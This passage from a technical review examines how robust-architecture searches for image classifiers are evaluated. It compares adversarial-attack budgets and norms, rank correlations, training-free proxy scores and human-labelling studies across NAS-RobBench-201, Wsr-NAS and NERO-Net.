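Adversarial training mostly preserves the ranking of the architectures. Clean accuracy after standard training correlates at 0.977 with clean accuracy after adversarial training, although the networks share no weights, and the FGSM rankings correlate at 0.931. The only exception is PGD accuracy after standard training, which has low correlations even with other measurements on the same networks, at 0.322 with clean accuracy and 0.487 with FGSM accuracy. The cause must therefore have something to do with how PGD at 8/255 acts on networks that have never trained against an attack.

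The most likely explanation is that PGD at this budget leaves almost no difference in accuracy by which to rank the architectures. Dong and colleagues gave four other designs standard training, and all four scored at or near zero under the same attack. If the NAS-Bench-201 networks all scored between 0% and 1% on 10,000 images, only 101 different scores would be possible, and an average of 64 architectures would share each one. Small random differences in training would then move an architecture hundreds of places in the ranking.

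Noise may not fully explain the changes in ranking, because rankings can also change systematically as scores approach zero. Wu and colleagues published figures that can be used to test this. They grouped their architectures by how many of the six edges carry the zero operation, took the most robust one from each group, and attacked it with PGD at increasing budgets. All figures are percentages on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training.

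| Edges removed | Clean | PGD 3/255 | PGD 8/255 | PGD 16/255 | PGD 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.46 | 69.24 | 48.26 | 17.74 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 79.28 | 68.74 | 47.98 | 17.44 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 78.42 | 67.79 | 47.11 | 17.39 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 74.56 | 64.72 | 44.42 | 15.99 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 53.20 | 45.28 | 31.91 | 13.93 | 1.93 |

The network with four edges removed is by far the worst for perturbations up to 16/255. At 32/255 it is the best, classifying about 193 images correctly compared with 83 for the full network. That difference is more than six standard errors, so the choice of test images doesn't explain it. A network with only two working operations per cell may respond less strongly to any change in its input, which would make it a poor classifier but also make a very large perturbation slightly less likely to change its prediction.

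The reversal involves five networks, and only one of them changes place substantially. Still, the training, weights and attack are the same across each row, so increasing the budget until the scores approach zero is enough to produce the reversal. After standard training, networks lose their accuracy at much smaller budgets, and the same kind of reversal could well occur by 8/255. Weak architectures would then no longer be at the bottom of the PGD ranking. That matters because the correlation normally depends on designs that do badly on every measure.

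The two research groups also used different versions of PGD. Jung and colleagues took forty steps towards the least likely class, while Wu and colleagues took twenty steps of 1/255 at the 8/255 budget. This difference probably contributed to the disagreement but is unlikely to have caused it alone. After adversarial training, single-step FGSM and twenty-step PGD order the architectures almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.998, so another version of PGD would probably give a similar order. The choice of attack matters far more after standard training, when FGSM often misses adversarial examples that PGD finds. Running one version of PGD on both sets of networks would separate the effect of training from the effect of the attack.

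A third possibility is a mismatch of units, though the results make this unlikely. Wu and colleagues normalise the images before the attack, and a budget of 8/255 applied directly to normalised values would be only about 1.6/255 in pixel units. The full network in the table above loses 31.2 points between clean accuracy and PGD at 8/255. That is 3.9 points per grey level, about the same as the TRADES network on RobustBench, whose budget is in pixel units. If the true budget were 1.6/255, the loss would be nearly 20 points per grey level, which would be very unusual for a network trained to resist that attack. RobNet-small, also trained with PGD-7 at 8/255, has nearly the same clean and PGD accuracies as the full network.

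The older dataset can't be checked this way because published PGD scores for networks with standard training vary too much between studies. But if its budget had been five times too small, its scores would have stayed further from zero, and the PGD ranking should have agreed better with the FGSM ranking than it did.

### What a high rank correlation leaves open

After adversarial training, PGD accuracy correlates at 0.985 with clean accuracy, which seems to imply that a search for robust architectures doesn't need to measure robustness. A search only cares about the best few architectures, though, and the correlation says little about them. For n architectures without ties, Spearman's coefficient is

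ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where d is the difference between an architecture's places in the two rankings. Solving for the typical difference (the square root of the mean of d²) gives

typical difference ≈ n √( (1 − ρ)/6 )

At ρ = 0.985, two rankings of the 6,466 architectures differ by about 320 places. Even the FGSM and PGD rankings, at ρ = 0.998, differ by about 120. For comparison, two unrelated rankings would differ by about 2,640 places, and the two PGD rankings, at ρ = 0.382, differ by about 2,080.

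If two rankings differed only in that one reversed the order of the top 1,000 architectures, the coefficient would still be 0.993, even though the best architecture in one ranking would be 1,000th in the other.

The disagreement here is less extreme, but Wu and colleagues observe that the clean and robust rankings match well among the poor architectures and less well among the good ones. They also compared the ten best architectures in each dataset, ranked by the average of FGSM and PGD accuracy at 3/255 and 8/255, and found a "notable difference" in both the architectures and their operations. The best architecture averages about 60% in the new dataset, which uses adversarial training, and only about 30% in the older one, which uses standard training. PGD leaves so little accuracy in the older dataset that FGSM probably accounts for most of that 30%, which would make the older top ten largely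 an FGSM ranking. The two top tens differ even though FGSM accuracy in the older dataset has a correlation of 0.937 with PGD accuracy in the new one.

How much accuracy a search loses from this depends on how far apart the top architectures are in accuracy. Wu and colleagues ran three search methods on their CIFAR-10 results, 100 times each, with 150 lookups per run. Regularised evolution keeps a population of networks, copies a good one with a small change, and discards the oldest. Random search takes the best of 150 random draws. The table shows average accuracies in percent for searches guided by clean accuracy and by PGD accuracy at 8/255.

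| Search method | Guided by | Clean | PGD 3/255 | PGD 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local search | Clean | 79.6 | 69.2 | 47.8 |
| Local search | PGD 8/255 | 79.4 | 68.9 | 48.1 |
| Regularised evolution | Clean | 79.1 | 68.8 | 47.6 |
| Regularised evolution | PGD 8/255 | 78.9 | 68.6 | 47.8 |
| Random search | Clean | 77.9 | 67.6 | 47.0 |
| Random search | PGD 8/255 | 77.1 | 67.1 | 47.1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that searching by a robust measure finds more robust architectures than searching by clean accuracy. Their results at 8/255 support this for all three methods, by 0.1 to 0.3 points. At 3/255, however, searching by clean accuracy did better than searching by PGD accuracy at 8/255 for all three methods, by 0.2 to 0.5 points, so a search guided by the wrong budget did slightly worse than one that ignored attacks. Guiding the search by FGSM at 8/255 instead of PGD did not change the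 averages at 8/255 for any of the three methods.

These differences are tiny. Switching from random to local search gains about a point under PGD at 8/255, several times more than changing the metric that guides the search. The best architecture in the dataset scores 48.2% under this attack, only 0.4 points above what local search reaches when guided by clean accuracy alone. Random search guided by PGD averages 47.1%, and the best of 150 random draws should rank roughly 43rd, in about the top 0.7% of the space. The top forty or so architectures therefore span only about a point.

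The standard error of one such accuracy is 0.5 points. Averaging over three seeds reduces the variation between training runs, but all the runs share the same test images. The highest of 6,466 measured scores also tends to be partly due to luck. Wu and colleagues describe no separate validation images for CIFAR-10, so the searches seem to have used the same test scores that were later reported as their results. This would slightly favour the search guided by PGD in the PGD column. Its 0.3-point advantage might shrink or disappear on new images.

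The choice of attack could also change the ranking near the top. Every accuracy in these comparisons comes from FGSM or PGD, and AutoAttack usually gives lower accuracies. If the drop varies between architectures by even a few tenths of a point, it can reorder the top forty. The AutoAttack column of NAS-RobBench-201 is better for choosing a single architecture.

Wu and colleagues made a partial check with Square Attack at 3/255. On the four denser networks in the earlier table, accuracy was 0.05 to 0.10 points higher under Square Attack than under PGD, as expected of an attack that uses less information about the network. On the sparsest network, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 44.27%, about a point below the 45.28% under PGD. Wu and colleagues count this as the only failed item in a list of checks for misleading gradients, and consider all five networks free of the problem. The other checks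 support their conclusion, since PGD beat FGSM every time and accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew. Still, a one-point gap is five times the threshold at which RobustBench flags an entry, so PGD probably overestimates the robustness of at least some sparse architectures. This wouldn't affect the top of the ranking, where 3×3 convolutions fill most of the edges.

### Scores that replace the attack

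Adversarially training the 150 candidates in one of those searches would take about 276 GPU-hours at NAS-RobBench-201's average training time. Researchers want a score that predicts robustness without training or attacking each candidate, and the two datasets let them test such scores on thousands of networks.

Besides the Jacobian score, which became unreliable at larger budgets, Jung and colleagues tested one based on the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss curves. It too predicted robustness well at small budgets and badly at large ones. An expansion of the loss around an image x helps to explain this:

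L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient and H the Hessian with respect to the image. If the attacker keeps the direction of δ and makes it larger, the gradient term grows in proportion to ε and the curvature term in proportion to ε². From 0.1/255 to 8/255, the gradient term grows 80-fold and the curvature term 6,400-fold, so a score based only on g misses more of the damage as ε increases. A score based on H includes the curvature term, but higher-order terms may also matter at 8/255, and both scores describe the network only at the original image.

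Near-zero accuracies may also explain the failure at large budgets. If PGD and APGD leave most networks with almost no correctly classified images, even a perfect measure of sensitivity couldn't predict how the networks rank. The Jacobian score continued to agree with the FGSM ranking, which fits this explanation because FGSM leaves the most accuracy after standard training. But it also fits the first explanation, because FGSM relies on the gradient alone. Testing the two scores on adversarially trained networks, which still have roughly 30% to 50% accuracy at 8/255, would help tell the explanations apart.

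Wu and colleagues examined a different family of scores, based on the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For two images xᵢ and xⱼ, the kernel's entry is the product of the network's gradients with respect to its weights W:

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ∇W f(xᵢ) · ∇W f(xⱼ)

The kernel matrix has an entry for each pair of images, which is large if adjusting the weights to change the network's output for one image also changes its output for the other. In theory, for very wide networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, this matrix determines how training proceeds, and its smallest eigenvalue helps to bound the error on new images. Computing the matrix requires no training. A robust version of the kernel uses attacked images in place of clean ones.

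On NAS-RobBench-201, robust kernels correlated better with accuracy than the clean kernel did, and kernels built with FGSM generally did better than those built with PGD. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend FGSM for building the kernels. A stronger attack such as PGD is not necessarily the better choice inside a search, even when the final test uses it.

Their theory allows the attacker any image within a Euclidean distance ρ of the original, which is an ℓ2 budget, but they train and test every network under ℓ∞. RACL has the same mismatch. The correlations on the dataset are therefore better evidence than the theorems for using these kernels under ℓ∞.

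When Wu and colleagues used such scores to choose an architecture, most of the results were close to that of random search. KNAS, which estimated the kernel from 50 attacked images, found a network with 47.2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. EigenNAS and NASWOT, two other methods that need no training, both reached 47.1%. Random search also reached 47.1% when PGD was used to select the best of 150 random draws, but it required training those 150 networks first. A fourth method, NASI, reached only 37.9%, so scores that need no training are not all equally reliable.

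Searches from the DARTS family did much worse. DARTS itself found a network with 21.3% accuracy under PGD, and AdvRush, which favors networks with a smooth loss, found one with 33.0%, 14 points below random search. This gap is weak evidence against smoothness as a guide to robustness, because the underlying DARTS search evidently failed in this space on clean images too, where its network scored only 33.2%. AdvRush improved on DARTS by nearly 12 points under PGD and 25 points on clean images.

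### Norms, sizes and training budgets outside the datasets

All the adversarial attacks in both datasets use ℓ∞, so nobody can look up whether the same architectures would rank highest under ℓ2. The tests take too little computation to explain the omission. Training one CIFAR-10 network in NAS-RobBench-201 takes 50 passes over 50,000 images, with eight gradient computations per image in each pass, or 20 million in all. Attacking 10,000 test images with 20-step PGD takes about 200,000, or 1% of that. If the trained weights still exist, adding an ℓ2 test to the whole dataset would take little computation compared with what Wu and colleagues have already used.

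The networks with standard training would suit this experiment even better, because their training favours neither norm. Using them would also show whether the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient rise and fall together across architectures. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that they do across training methods, but tested only one architecture. The budgets would have to be small enough to keep most networks' accuracy under attack well above zero.

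The corruption tests come closest to a different threat model. Wu and colleagues tested their networks on 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and noise, at five levels of severity. At the highest level, the correlation between accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and accuracy under corruption was between 0.918 and 0.989 for 14 of the 15 kinds, but −0.574 for contrast changes. An architecture chosen for its ℓ∞ robustness would therefore tend to handle strong contrast changes worse than most. Wu and colleagues note that their networks no longer withstand fog or contrast changes at that level, yet the correlation for fog is 0.918, so low accuracy doesn't always remove the correlation. This is one more reason to check the near-zero explanation for PGD directly.

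The search space also limits the results. Every network has the same skeleton with at most 64 channels, so the datasets can't show whether the best small cell is also the best in a network the size of a WideResNet-70-16. Wu and colleagues list the lack of vision transformers and the small number of architectures as limitations of their work.

The two datasets also cover only two training budgets, zero and 8/255. The nonzero budget is 8/255 even for ImageNet-16-120, although RobustBench and RobNet use 4/255 for full-sized ImageNet. Clean rankings barely change between the two budgets, so a budget in between would probably preserve the broad order of architectures. But the top ten did change, and interpolating between the two budgets can't identify which architectures would lead at 4/255. Retraining all 6,466 networks at 4/255 on CIFAR-10 with one seed would take about 12,000 GPU-hours.

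## Experiments and arguments on the size of the budget

The architecture that is most accurate at a budget of 8/255 may be less accurate than another at other budgets, because accuracy curves can cross. In this invented example, architectures E and F received the same adversarial training and are tested with the same attack. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | Average |
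|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 65 | 50 | 25 | 8 | 37 |
| F | 60 | 47 | 33 | 20 | 40 |

A search that tests only at 8/255 picks E by 3 points, while one that averages the four budgets equally picks F by 3 points. The choice of weights also matters. With 40% on each of the two smaller budgets and 10% on each of the two larger ones, E leads again, by 1.2 points.

In an equal average, each image contributes the share of the tested budgets at which the network still classifies it correctly. If the budgets run in very small steps from 0 to a maximum M, the average approaches

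(1/M) × average over images of min(r, M)

where r is, as before, an image's distance to its nearest adversarial example. The average therefore rewards every increase in distance up to M, while accuracy at 8/255 rewards only those that take r past 8/255. Clean errors lower the average too, because they count as r = 0. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns for this reason that the area under the curve doesn't fairly compare networks with different clean accuracies.

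### How Wsr-NAS searches at several budgets

In *Neural Architecture Search for Wide Spectrum Adversarial Robustness*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2023) built Wsr-NAS, a search that scores candidates at up to eleven budgets. They argue that a network optimised at one small budget may do badly against the larger perturbations that real attackers could use.

Wsr-NAS learns a weight for every candidate operation, like other searches in the DARTS family. At each step it samples an architecture from the supernet and trains it adversarially for one pass over half of the CIFAR-10 training images. It then attacks the architecture on the other half at three budgets. An estimator φ supplies perturbations for the remaining budgets, of which there are three in the search for a network called WsrNet-Basic and eight in the search for WsrNet-Plus:

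δ̂ = φ(x, δ₁, δ₂, δ₃, ε̂)

The estimator takes the image x, the three real perturbations and the new budget ε̂ as inputs. It starts from a weighted average of the real perturbations at the neighbouring budgets and adds a learned correction. It trains on a memory of 600 recent examples, which lets it adapt as the supernet changes, and minimises the squared difference between its output and a real attack's perturbation.

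The search measures the architecture's loss on clean images and at every budget, and stores these losses with the architecture's weights H. From these records a small network ψ learns to predict all the losses from H alone:

(L_clean, L₁, …, Lₙ) ≈ ψ(H)

The search then adjusts the weights to lower

α L_clean + β (β₁L₁ + … + βₙLₙ), with α + β = 1 and β₁ + … + βₙ = 1

By default, α is 0.8. If six budgets share the remaining 0.2 equally, each has a weight of about 0.03. A gradient through ψ takes much less computation than a gradient through the supernet for every set of attacked images. At the end, the search keeps the operations with the largest weights.

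With six budgets, the search took 3.6 GPU-days, compared with 5.2 when every perturbation came from a real attack. With eleven budgets, it took 4.0 GPU-days, compared with an estimated 7.4.

The estimated perturbations are somewhat weaker than real ones. Cheng and colleagues tested both on seven networks, whose average accuracy fell from 73.0% on clean data to 38.7% with real perturbations and 43.6% with estimated ones. With the weighted average but no learned correction, it fell only to 67.4%. The printed formula for that weighted average gives more weight to the more distant of the two neighbouring budgets. This may be a misprint, or it may partly explain the poor result.

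### Results at four budgets

Cheng and colleagues compared retrained networks by their average accuracy under PGD at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.03, 0.10, 0.17 and 0.25 (about 7.7/255, 26/255, 43/255 and 64/255). The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results in percent.

| Network | Training | Clean | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-large | PGD-7 | 78.6 | 49.4 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 13.8 |
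| WsrNet-Robust | PGD-7 | 78.3 | 48.4 | 27.2 | 20.3 | 15.5 | 27.9 |
| WsrNet-Basic | PGD-7 | 80.8 | 48.9 | 22.3 | 15.7 | 12.4 | 24.8 |
| RACL | PGD-7 | 80.7 | 47.9 | 22.4 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 23.4 |
| AdvRush | PGD-7 | 82.0 | 48.7 | 22.3 | 10.8 | 4.9 | 21.7 |
| WsrNet-Basic | TRADES | 90.4 | 45.9 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 9.4 | 22.4 |
| RACL | TRADES | 91.0 | 46.9 | 11.6 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 15.4 |
| AdvRush | TRADES | 91.6 | 48.2 | 11.8 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 15.8 |

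RobNet-large and WsrNet-Robust have almost the same clean accuracy, but WsrNet-Robust has twice the average robust accuracy. RobNet-large leads by a point at a budget of 0.03 and trails by 24 points at 0.10, so the measured curves cross as in the invented example. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that at 0.03 their networks can score one or two points below the best existing ones.

Much of this gap may not be due to architecture. WsrNet-Robust is the same design as WsrNet-Basic, retrained with settings that trade clean accuracy for robustness. Those settings alone account for 3.1 of the 14.1 points between WsrNet-Robust and RobNet-large. Cheng and colleagues also tuned the PGD-7 retraining of RACL and AdvRush, whose results they recreated, but they don't list RobNet-large among the networks they tuned.

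A fairer comparison is between WsrNet-Basic and RACL after PGD-7 training, since retraining was tuned for both and their clean accuracies differ by only 0.1 points. WsrNet-Basic leads by 1.4 points on average, and most of that lead comes from the budgets of 0.17 and 0.25.

The training method can also reverse the ranking by average accuracy. RACL leads AdvRush by 23.4% to 21.7% after PGD-7 training, but AdvRush leads by 15.8% to 15.4% after TRADES training. AdvRush leads at a budget of 0.03 under both methods, so the single-budget ranking is more stable in this case. The reversal comes from the larger budgets, where RACL keeps some accuracy after PGD-7 training but almost none after TRADES. The 0.4-point difference after TRADES could easily be due to variation between training runs.

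Searching at more budgets explains only a small part of the improvement over earlier searches. With TRADES training and real attacks throughout, searches at one, three and six budgets gave average accuracies of 21.7%, 22.1% and 22.9%. The single-budget version was about six points ahead of RACL and AdvRush, so most of that lead must come from other differences in the search or the retraining. The search at eleven budgets produced WsrNet-Plus, which reached 24.2%.

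The advantage is also small on ImageNet, where Cheng and colleagues retrained the designs and averaged their accuracy under attack over six budgets from 0.015 to 0.09. WsrNet-Basic averaged 9.0% and RACL 8.5%. AdvRush averaged 4.1%, but its training may have gone badly, since its clean accuracy was 31.5%, compared with 56.1% for RACL.

The budget used in training affects the average as well. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 and at 16/255. With PGD training, the larger budget lowered clean accuracy from 81.12% to 64.93% and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 48.58% to 46.21%. It raised accuracy at 16/255 under GAMA-PGD, a strong gradient attack, from 15.77% to 26.73%. A test at 8/255 therefore favours the network trained at 8/255, while an equal average of the two tests favours the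 network trained at 16/255 by about four points. With TRADES, training at 16/255 lowered accuracy at both test budgets, so there is no general rule for correcting a comparison between networks trained at different budgets.

### Signs that PGD fails at the larger budgets

Cheng and colleagues report accuracies at large budgets that are hard to believe. WsrNet-Robust scores 27.2% at a budget of 0.10. The network that Addepalli and colleagues trained at 16/255 scored slightly less when tested at 16/255, although 0.10 is 1.6 times as large. Wu and colleagues attacked five NAS-RobBench-201 networks with increasing budgets, and all five fell below 2% at 32/255, but WsrNet-Robust still scores 20.3% at 43/255.

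At a budget of 0.25, the network scores 15.5% against PGD, above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by Carlini and colleagues, recommends checking that accuracy falls to the level of guessing at high distortion, and notes that ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. A network can hardly be robust to changes that make images unrecognisable, so PGD probably missed many adversarial examples.

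The FGSM results support the same conclusion. RobNet-large scores 5.6 points higher under FGSM than under PGD at 0.03. The difference is 9.8 points for RACL after PGD-7 training, 13.3 for WsrNet-Basic and 18.8 for WsrNet-Robust. Ranking the four networks by accuracy at 0.25 gives the same order. A large difference suggests that the gradient at the original image poorly predicts the loss some distance away, which makes FGSM's single long step ineffective.

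PGD takes shorter steps than FGSM, but Cheng and colleagues set the step size to 2.5/20 of ε, so it grows with the budget. At ε = 0.25 each step is about 0.031, or 8/255, which is the length of FGSM's single step at the usual budget. If these networks resist FGSM because its steps are too long, they may resist PGD at 0.25 for the same reason. Four networks are too few to establish this, and other explanations are possible. Running PGD with more and shorter steps, or APGD, which shrinks its steps as it runs, would test this directly.

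Cheng and colleagues put their AutoAttack results in an appendix and compare architectures by average accuracy under PGD. If a stronger attack reduced all the accuracies at budgets of 0.10 and above to a few percent, the average would depend almost entirely on accuracy at 0.03, where the networks in the table are within 3.5 points of each other.

### When a larger budget changes the label

Large budgets would cause a problem even with a perfect attack, because they let the attacker change what the image shows. If the attacker turns a picture of a horse into a convincing picture of a dog, the test counts a network that still answers "horse" as robust, although that answer is now wrong.

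*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an invariance-based adversarial example as a perturbed image for which people change their answer but the network doesn't. For an image x, let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its true class. A network that gives the same answer for every perturbation within a budget above ε\*(x) must misclassify at least one image. Below ε\*(x), robustness doesn't force this error, but the network may still fail on larger perturbations that don't change the class. To avoid both errors, a norm would have to rank every perturbation that changes the class as larger than every one that doesn't. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

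They tested how often altering an MNIST digit changes the label people give it. For each digit, their program looked for the most similar training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit towards it as far as the ℓ∞ budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

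| ℓ∞ budget | Labels changed, program | Labels changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

These rates are lower bounds, since a better method might change more labels. RACL's MNIST experiments used the budget of 0.3.

Even a correct proof that a network will keep its original label doesn't help if the budget is large enough to change the label people give. One MNIST network had a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with the people 12% of the time.

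Adversarial training made this error more common. On digits that were altered with a budget of 0.3 and that people had relabelled, a network with standard training matched the new labels in 33% of cases, while one adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. A search that rewards accuracy at too large a budget could therefore select architectures that ignore real changes in the image.

For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues rely on earlier work that found perturbations of 25/255 can reliably fool human labellers and 32/255 is enough to blend one class into another. Addepalli and colleagues call robustness at 32/255 "not of practical relevance", because attacks that large often change the label. They treat 16/255 as an intermediate case, in which only some perturbations change how the image looks to people. Three of the four budgets in the Wsr-NAS average are above 25/255, and two are above 32/255.

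Testing above 8/255 is still worthwhile because an attacker can use any larger perturbation that leaves the image's true class unchanged. Addepalli and colleagues therefore test at 16/255 with gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack. They argue that gradient attacks on a robust network tend to add features of the wrong class to the image, while Square Attack mostly leaves the subject recognisable.

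### Human accuracy at 8/255

Addepalli and colleagues consider perturbations of 8/255 imperceptible on CIFAR-10 and conclude that they leave the label unchanged. They support this with example images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), after asking people to label attacked images.

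They used their own WideResNet-94-16, which leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ranking and misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these images and then the clean versions, rating their confidence in each answer as low or high. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked versions.

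The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, and each did at least 21% worse than on the clean versions. GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of these four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. Removing all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

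Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%. This figure assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, which nobody checked. It also doesn't measure how robust people are, because AutoAttack alters images to fool the network, not people. An attack aimed at people could lower their accuracy further within the same budget.

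The count of 727 may also be too high because it can include images that were unclear before the attack. The network's clean accuracy is 93.68%, so it misclassifies about 630 test images without any attack, and those images are probably harder than average for people too. The validity rule uses only the answers to the attacked version, so it can't separate images that were already unclear from those the attack made unclear. The drop in the labellers' accuracy between clean and attacked versions is better evidence that perturbations of 8/255 can hide or change the subject. There were only three labellers, all from the research team, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Bartoldson and colleagues have put some of the images in a public quiz to collect more answers.

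*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) supports Bartoldson and colleagues with example images in which attacks within 8/255 change the class a person sees. The paper defends multi-resolution self-ensembles against published attacks that had exceeded the stated budget, so its author has a stake in arguing that some successful attacks shouldn't count.

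*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey of 330 people who judged whether images had been perturbed, at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The instructions gave an image at 8/255 as the example of a highly perturbed one, so it is hard to call that budget imperceptible. But people can notice a perturbation and still recognise the subject, so a survey about visibility can't show whether labels change.

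The invalid images affect a comparison of architectures only if the networks score differently on them. If two networks fail on all 727, removing those images multiplies both scores by the same factor and does not change the ranking. The ranking can change if one network still predicts the original label for images that now show something else.

The problem is probably smaller for the networks in most search papers, which score around 50% at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that adversarial images fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust. As networks improve, more of the remaining errors at 8/255 will likely be on images whose label is in doubt, so small differences near the top of a leaderboard are the hardest to interpret.

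### Reporting a curve instead of one score

The usual advice is to report robust accuracy over a range of budgets. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues say that omitting a curve of attack success against budget can invalidate a robustness claim, and they ask researchers to justify any bound on the attacker. The curve also helps reveal failed attacks like those suspected in Wsr-NAS. For an attack such as PGD, Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search for each image to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds. For a single-number summary of an attack with no size limit, they recommend the mean or median distance to an adversarial example.

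*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adopted curves of accuracy against perturbation budget because accuracy at a few chosen budgets may not fully show how a network behaves. Risse and colleagues want these curves to become the standard tool, and add that any threshold should suit the data set. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still recommends the curve as the main evaluation tool, so curves evidently have not replaced the single score.

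A curve is harder to use inside a search, which has to rank the candidates. If one architecture is better at every relevant budget, it ranks first under any weighting, but if the curves cross, the researchers have to decide which budgets matter, preferably before they see the results. On CIFAR-10, the evidence about labels supports giving most of the weight to budgets up to 8/255 and very little to those above 16/255. Among budgets up to 8/255, the choice may not matter much, since Wu and colleagues' searches guided by clean accuracy and by PGD at 8/255 ended within half a point of each other.

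Reporting the curve for the final networks takes little computation. For a network trained like those in NAS-RobBench-201, 20-step PGD tests at eight budgets would add about 8% to the gradient computations of training.

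## Experiments with a second norm or another kind of attack

An accuracy curve over many budgets still describes only one norm. Most searches for robust architectures use ℓ∞, so researchers need other attacks to find out whether a design keeps its advantage outside that setting. They can change the threat model by using another norm or another type of change, such as rotating the image. They can also use another attack algorithm, which leaves the threat model the same.

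### The search behind NERO-Net

Valentim and colleagues evolved NERO-Net under ℓ∞ at 8/255, the most studied threat model, and then also tested it under ℓ2. They ran the search five times, and each run produced 400 candidates by making four mutated copies of the current network in each of 100 generations. Mutations could add, copy, remove or reconnect layers, or change training settings such as the learning rate. The search started from NSGA-Net, a small network that an earlier evolutionary search had chosen for clean accuracy and low computation. They gave each candidate 10 to 30 minutes of standard training on 43,000 images, then attacked it with FGSM on 3,500 others.

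The fitness function was

F = (1 + β²) · C · A / (C + β² · A), with β = 4

where C is clean accuracy and A is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. Dividing through gives F = 17 / (16/C + 1/A), a harmonic mean in which clean accuracy has sixteen times the weight. The best candidate had C = 87.49% and A = 33.25%, so F = 0.798. Around those values, one more point of clean accuracy raises F by about 0.8 points, and one more point of A raises it by about 0.3.

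Near A = 0, however, F is roughly 17A, and clean accuracy hardly affects it. This strengthens the argument against using a stronger attack in the search, because it would push every candidate's A towards zero. After longer standard training, the final network scored 47.88% under FGSM but 0.13% under 20-step PGD. On the 3,500 images used in the search, 0.13% is about four images. A search guided by PGD at 8/255 would have ranked candidates by chance results on a few images, while giving almost no weight to clean accuracy.

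The definition of A also gave high scores to networks that put every image in one class. A network that always outputs "dog" classifies the dog images correctly, with or without an attack, so its A is close to 100%. With C = 10%, its fitness is about 0.11, higher than that of a network with 90% clean accuracy and an A below 0.7%. Valentim and colleagues had seen such networks in preliminary runs, so they penalised any candidate that put more than 90% of the images in one class, and they rewarded clean accuracy alone until the population averaged 80%.

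### A ranking that changes with the norm

For the final comparison, Valentim and colleagues trained NERO-Net and NSGA-Net ten times each with standard training and ten times with PGD-7 adversarial training at 8/255. After adversarial training, NSGA-Net had higher accuracy under ℓ∞ AutoAttack (47.13% vs. 40.40%), but NERO-Net had higher accuracy under ℓ2 at 0.5 (70.98% vs. 60.79%).

These figures use the same definition as A. Multiplying them by clean accuracy gives ordinary robust accuracy, shown here in percent. FGM is the one-step ℓ2 counterpart of FGSM.

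| Test | NSGA-Net, standard training | NERO-Net, standard training | NSGA-Net, adversarial training | NERO-Net, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.6 | 93.5 | 84.9 | 84.1 |
| ℓ∞, FGSM | 38.0 | 44.8 | 55.1 | 50.5 |
| ℓ∞, PGD-20 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 43.1 | 37.6 |
| ℓ∞, AutoAttack | – | – | 40.0 | 34.0 |
| ℓ2, FGM | 52.5 | 54.5 | 64.7 | 65.5 |
| ℓ2, PGD-20 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 54.7 | 61.2 |
| ℓ2, reduced AutoAttack | – | – | 51.6 | 59.7 |

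The ranking still reverses after the conversion, with NSGA-Net leading by 6.0 points under ℓ∞ and trailing by 8.1 under ℓ2. Scores varied by only about a point between training runs, so random variation in training doesn't explain gaps this large.

NERO-Net beats the network it evolved from by 6.8 points under FGSM after standard training, which is what the search measured. After adversarial training, the earlier network does better than NERO-Net under the same attack, norm and budget. Valentim and colleagues acknowledge that the fittest network under standard training may not be the fittest under another kind of training.

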